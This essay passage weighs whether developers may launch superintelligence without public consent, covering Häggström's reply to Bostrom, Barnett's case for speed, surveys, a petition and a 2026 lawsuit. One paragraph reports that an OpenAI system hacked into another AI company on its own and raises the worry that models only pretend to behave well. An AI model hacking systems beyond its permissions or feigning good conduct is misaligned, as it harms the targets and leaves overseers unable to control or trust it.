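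Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, objects that Bostrom's paper has "not a word about consent" and thinks the omission suggests an elitist mindset. He is right about the omission. Bostrom could answer that he was only working out what would benefit people, just as a doctor can estimate a patient's odds before asking what the patient wants. That would be a reasonable defence, but it would also mean that a developer couldn't cite the paper as a reason not to ask for people's consent.

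Häggström also doubts that the models represent what people want. They mostly count the length and quality of each person's own life, whereas he cares about future generations too. Bostrom does discuss love for other people. He thinks concern for grandchildren, who would benefit from waiting, roughly cancels out concern for grandparents, who would benefit from speed. But this covers only relatives who are already alive. Bostrom also warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, partly because people may misunderstand those interests. Häggström calls overriding people's preferences for that reason paternalism, and he rejects it when it would mean a 95% chance that everyone dies.

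A 95% risk is an extreme example. In Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately at that risk is best only if waiting would reduce it by less than about 0.06% a year. But Häggström's point about paternalism holds equally well at a 10% risk. A competent adult who understands the odds and doesn't want to bet her life on reaching the age of 1,000 isn't confused about her interests.

Consent to a project like this is harder to define. In 2025 Häggström suggested that the closest comparison may be geoengineering, deliberately changing the climate, because it could also affect almost everyone on Earth. Individual vetoes would forbid most such projects, so in his reply to Bostrom he asks for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He thinks the question should cover more than extinction, because even successful AI could upend every part of the labour market and transform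 society.

People who lost a majority vote would still face a risk they had refused, and the majority can't waive their complaints for them. But a vote would give each adult a say before anyone took the risk, and the losing side could try to reverse the decision. Democracies use votes to settle whether to build nuclear power stations or go to war, which also put people who disagree at risk. That makes majority consent a plausible minimum requirement, though probably not enough by itself. If most people voted for a 50% chance of killing everyone, the rest could still reasonably say that nobody had the right to impose that risk on them.

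Supporters of faster AI development might object that Häggström requires consent for launching superintelligence but not for delaying it, even though dying patients never agreed to wait. A long ban would also need democratic support. That is a reason to let the same voters, including those patients, choose between launch and delay, but it doesn't justify letting a company choose for them.

### Barnett's case for speed

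Many supporters of speed don't rely on Bostrom's 1,400 years. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects faster medical progress and much greater prosperity for billions of people alive today. He thinks AI systems that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. If so, the disaster would kill eight billion people but wouldn't end the future of intelligent life, and we should weigh the danger to those people against what AI could do for them. Barnett adds that AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to help people enormously, for example by curing ageing.

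Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people would die who might have lived.

We can check these judgements by counting deaths. At the current rate, about 620 million people die in a decade, so "nearly a billion" is too high. But lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves only 80 million people on average, so Barnett's second judgement still holds if AI could prevent even a modest share of those deaths. If AI would prevent every death from the day of its launch, a delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points per year. A one-year delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore save more people, on average, than would die because of the delay. If AI would prevent fewer deaths, delay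 is easier to justify.

Barnett doubts that a delay would achieve even that. He thinks the risk of extinction is very low, and that technologies such as planes and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This is a good argument for releasing systems whose failures people can survive, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone.

In January 2026 Barnett saw no evidence that AI models were only pretending to behave well. In July an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The incident makes AI models' good behaviour in ordinary conversations look less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that they are pretending.

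Barnett also prefers a presumption of liberty to a presumption of caution, because governments can only enforce caution by coercing people. This argument is persuasive when innovators mainly risk their own money and safety. But people who don't want to risk their lives on someone else's project have a claim to liberty too.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the online companion to their book that alternatives such as narrow AI tools and brain preservation would probably give the sick a better chance than superintelligence. They expect superintelligence to kill the people it was supposed to save. If they are right, waiting is clearly better for the sick. But if the risk of that outcome were 10%, a woman with a year to live would have a much better chance of surviving with an early launch that could cure her, unless another treatment arrived in time.

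Bostrom's models support part of their reply, because an effective treatment for ageing would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if we knew age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would do less harm than a ten-year delay does at current death rates.

Barnett doubts that narrow tools could achieve this. He argues that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More spending on research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large plants for making liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to help far more than specialised medical AI, but thinks that what makes them useful also makes them dangerous. If he is right, the sick have more to lose from waiting than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

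*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* also raises a complaint about consent, which applies whoever is right about the medicine. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a possible cure, and nobody has asked those families and countrymen either.

### What people say when someone asks

Sick people may not want what healthy people expect them to want. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The relatives or others who might have decided for them underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

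Bostrom uses the study to argue that long lives stay valuable in old age, which supports his case for extending them. The study also suggests that frail people, who should favour an early launch according to his model, may be very reluctant to give up the time they have. Giving up a month for certain is very different from taking a gamble that might win centuries, so we can't infer how these patients would have answered a question about AI. But the mistakes of the people who knew them are a good reason to ask patients directly.

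In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were going ahead without broad public consent. It said more than 15,000 people had signed the statement by 22 October.

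The signatures prove that many people object, so developers can't claim that nobody has refused. But they are weak evidence of how common that view is, because people who disagree with a petition don't sign it. The Statement also demands public support as a separate condition from safety, so the signatories want the public to have a say even if scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe. It doesn't specify whose support would count or how anyone should measure it.

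Surveys are a better guide to how common an opinion is. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the text, cited survey results. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, and 64% opposed developing superhuman AI before there was proof that it was safe. If these figures are representative, developers are far from having the solid majority that Häggström asks for.

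Some of the other 95% may accept some risk, because someone who wants AI companies to follow just a few more rules would also reject "unregulated" development. The 64% set a condition instead of refusing outright, but the word "proof" doesn't show how much risk they would tolerate. A survey could test Bostrom's case more directly by telling people the chance of extinction, the possible gain in years of life and the length of the delay. It could compare the answers of people who are old or ill with those of people who are young and healthy. Even a well-designed survey wouldn't amount to consent, because respondents would be giving an opinion, not authorising anyone to act on it.

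On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to halt the development and release of new AI models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026), they claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. In the complaint, quoted by Swenson, they argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

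By suing, the four organisations have clearly and publicly refused consent, but neither they nor the five companies can decide for everyone. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and ask the court to treat practices such as developing superintelligence as unlawful. As of that report on 13 November, no court had ruled. A judge could decide the legal question without considering whether the public had agreed to anything, so a victory for the companies would not give them the public's consent.

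Elections come closer to what Häggström wants. The lawsuit followed American midterm elections in which the Democrats won back control of Congress, and Swenson reports that they are stressing the need to regulate AI. Congress could decide how much risk companies may take and give independent inspectors the power to stop them. But only Americans could vote in those elections, and they are about 4% of the people whose lives are at stake.
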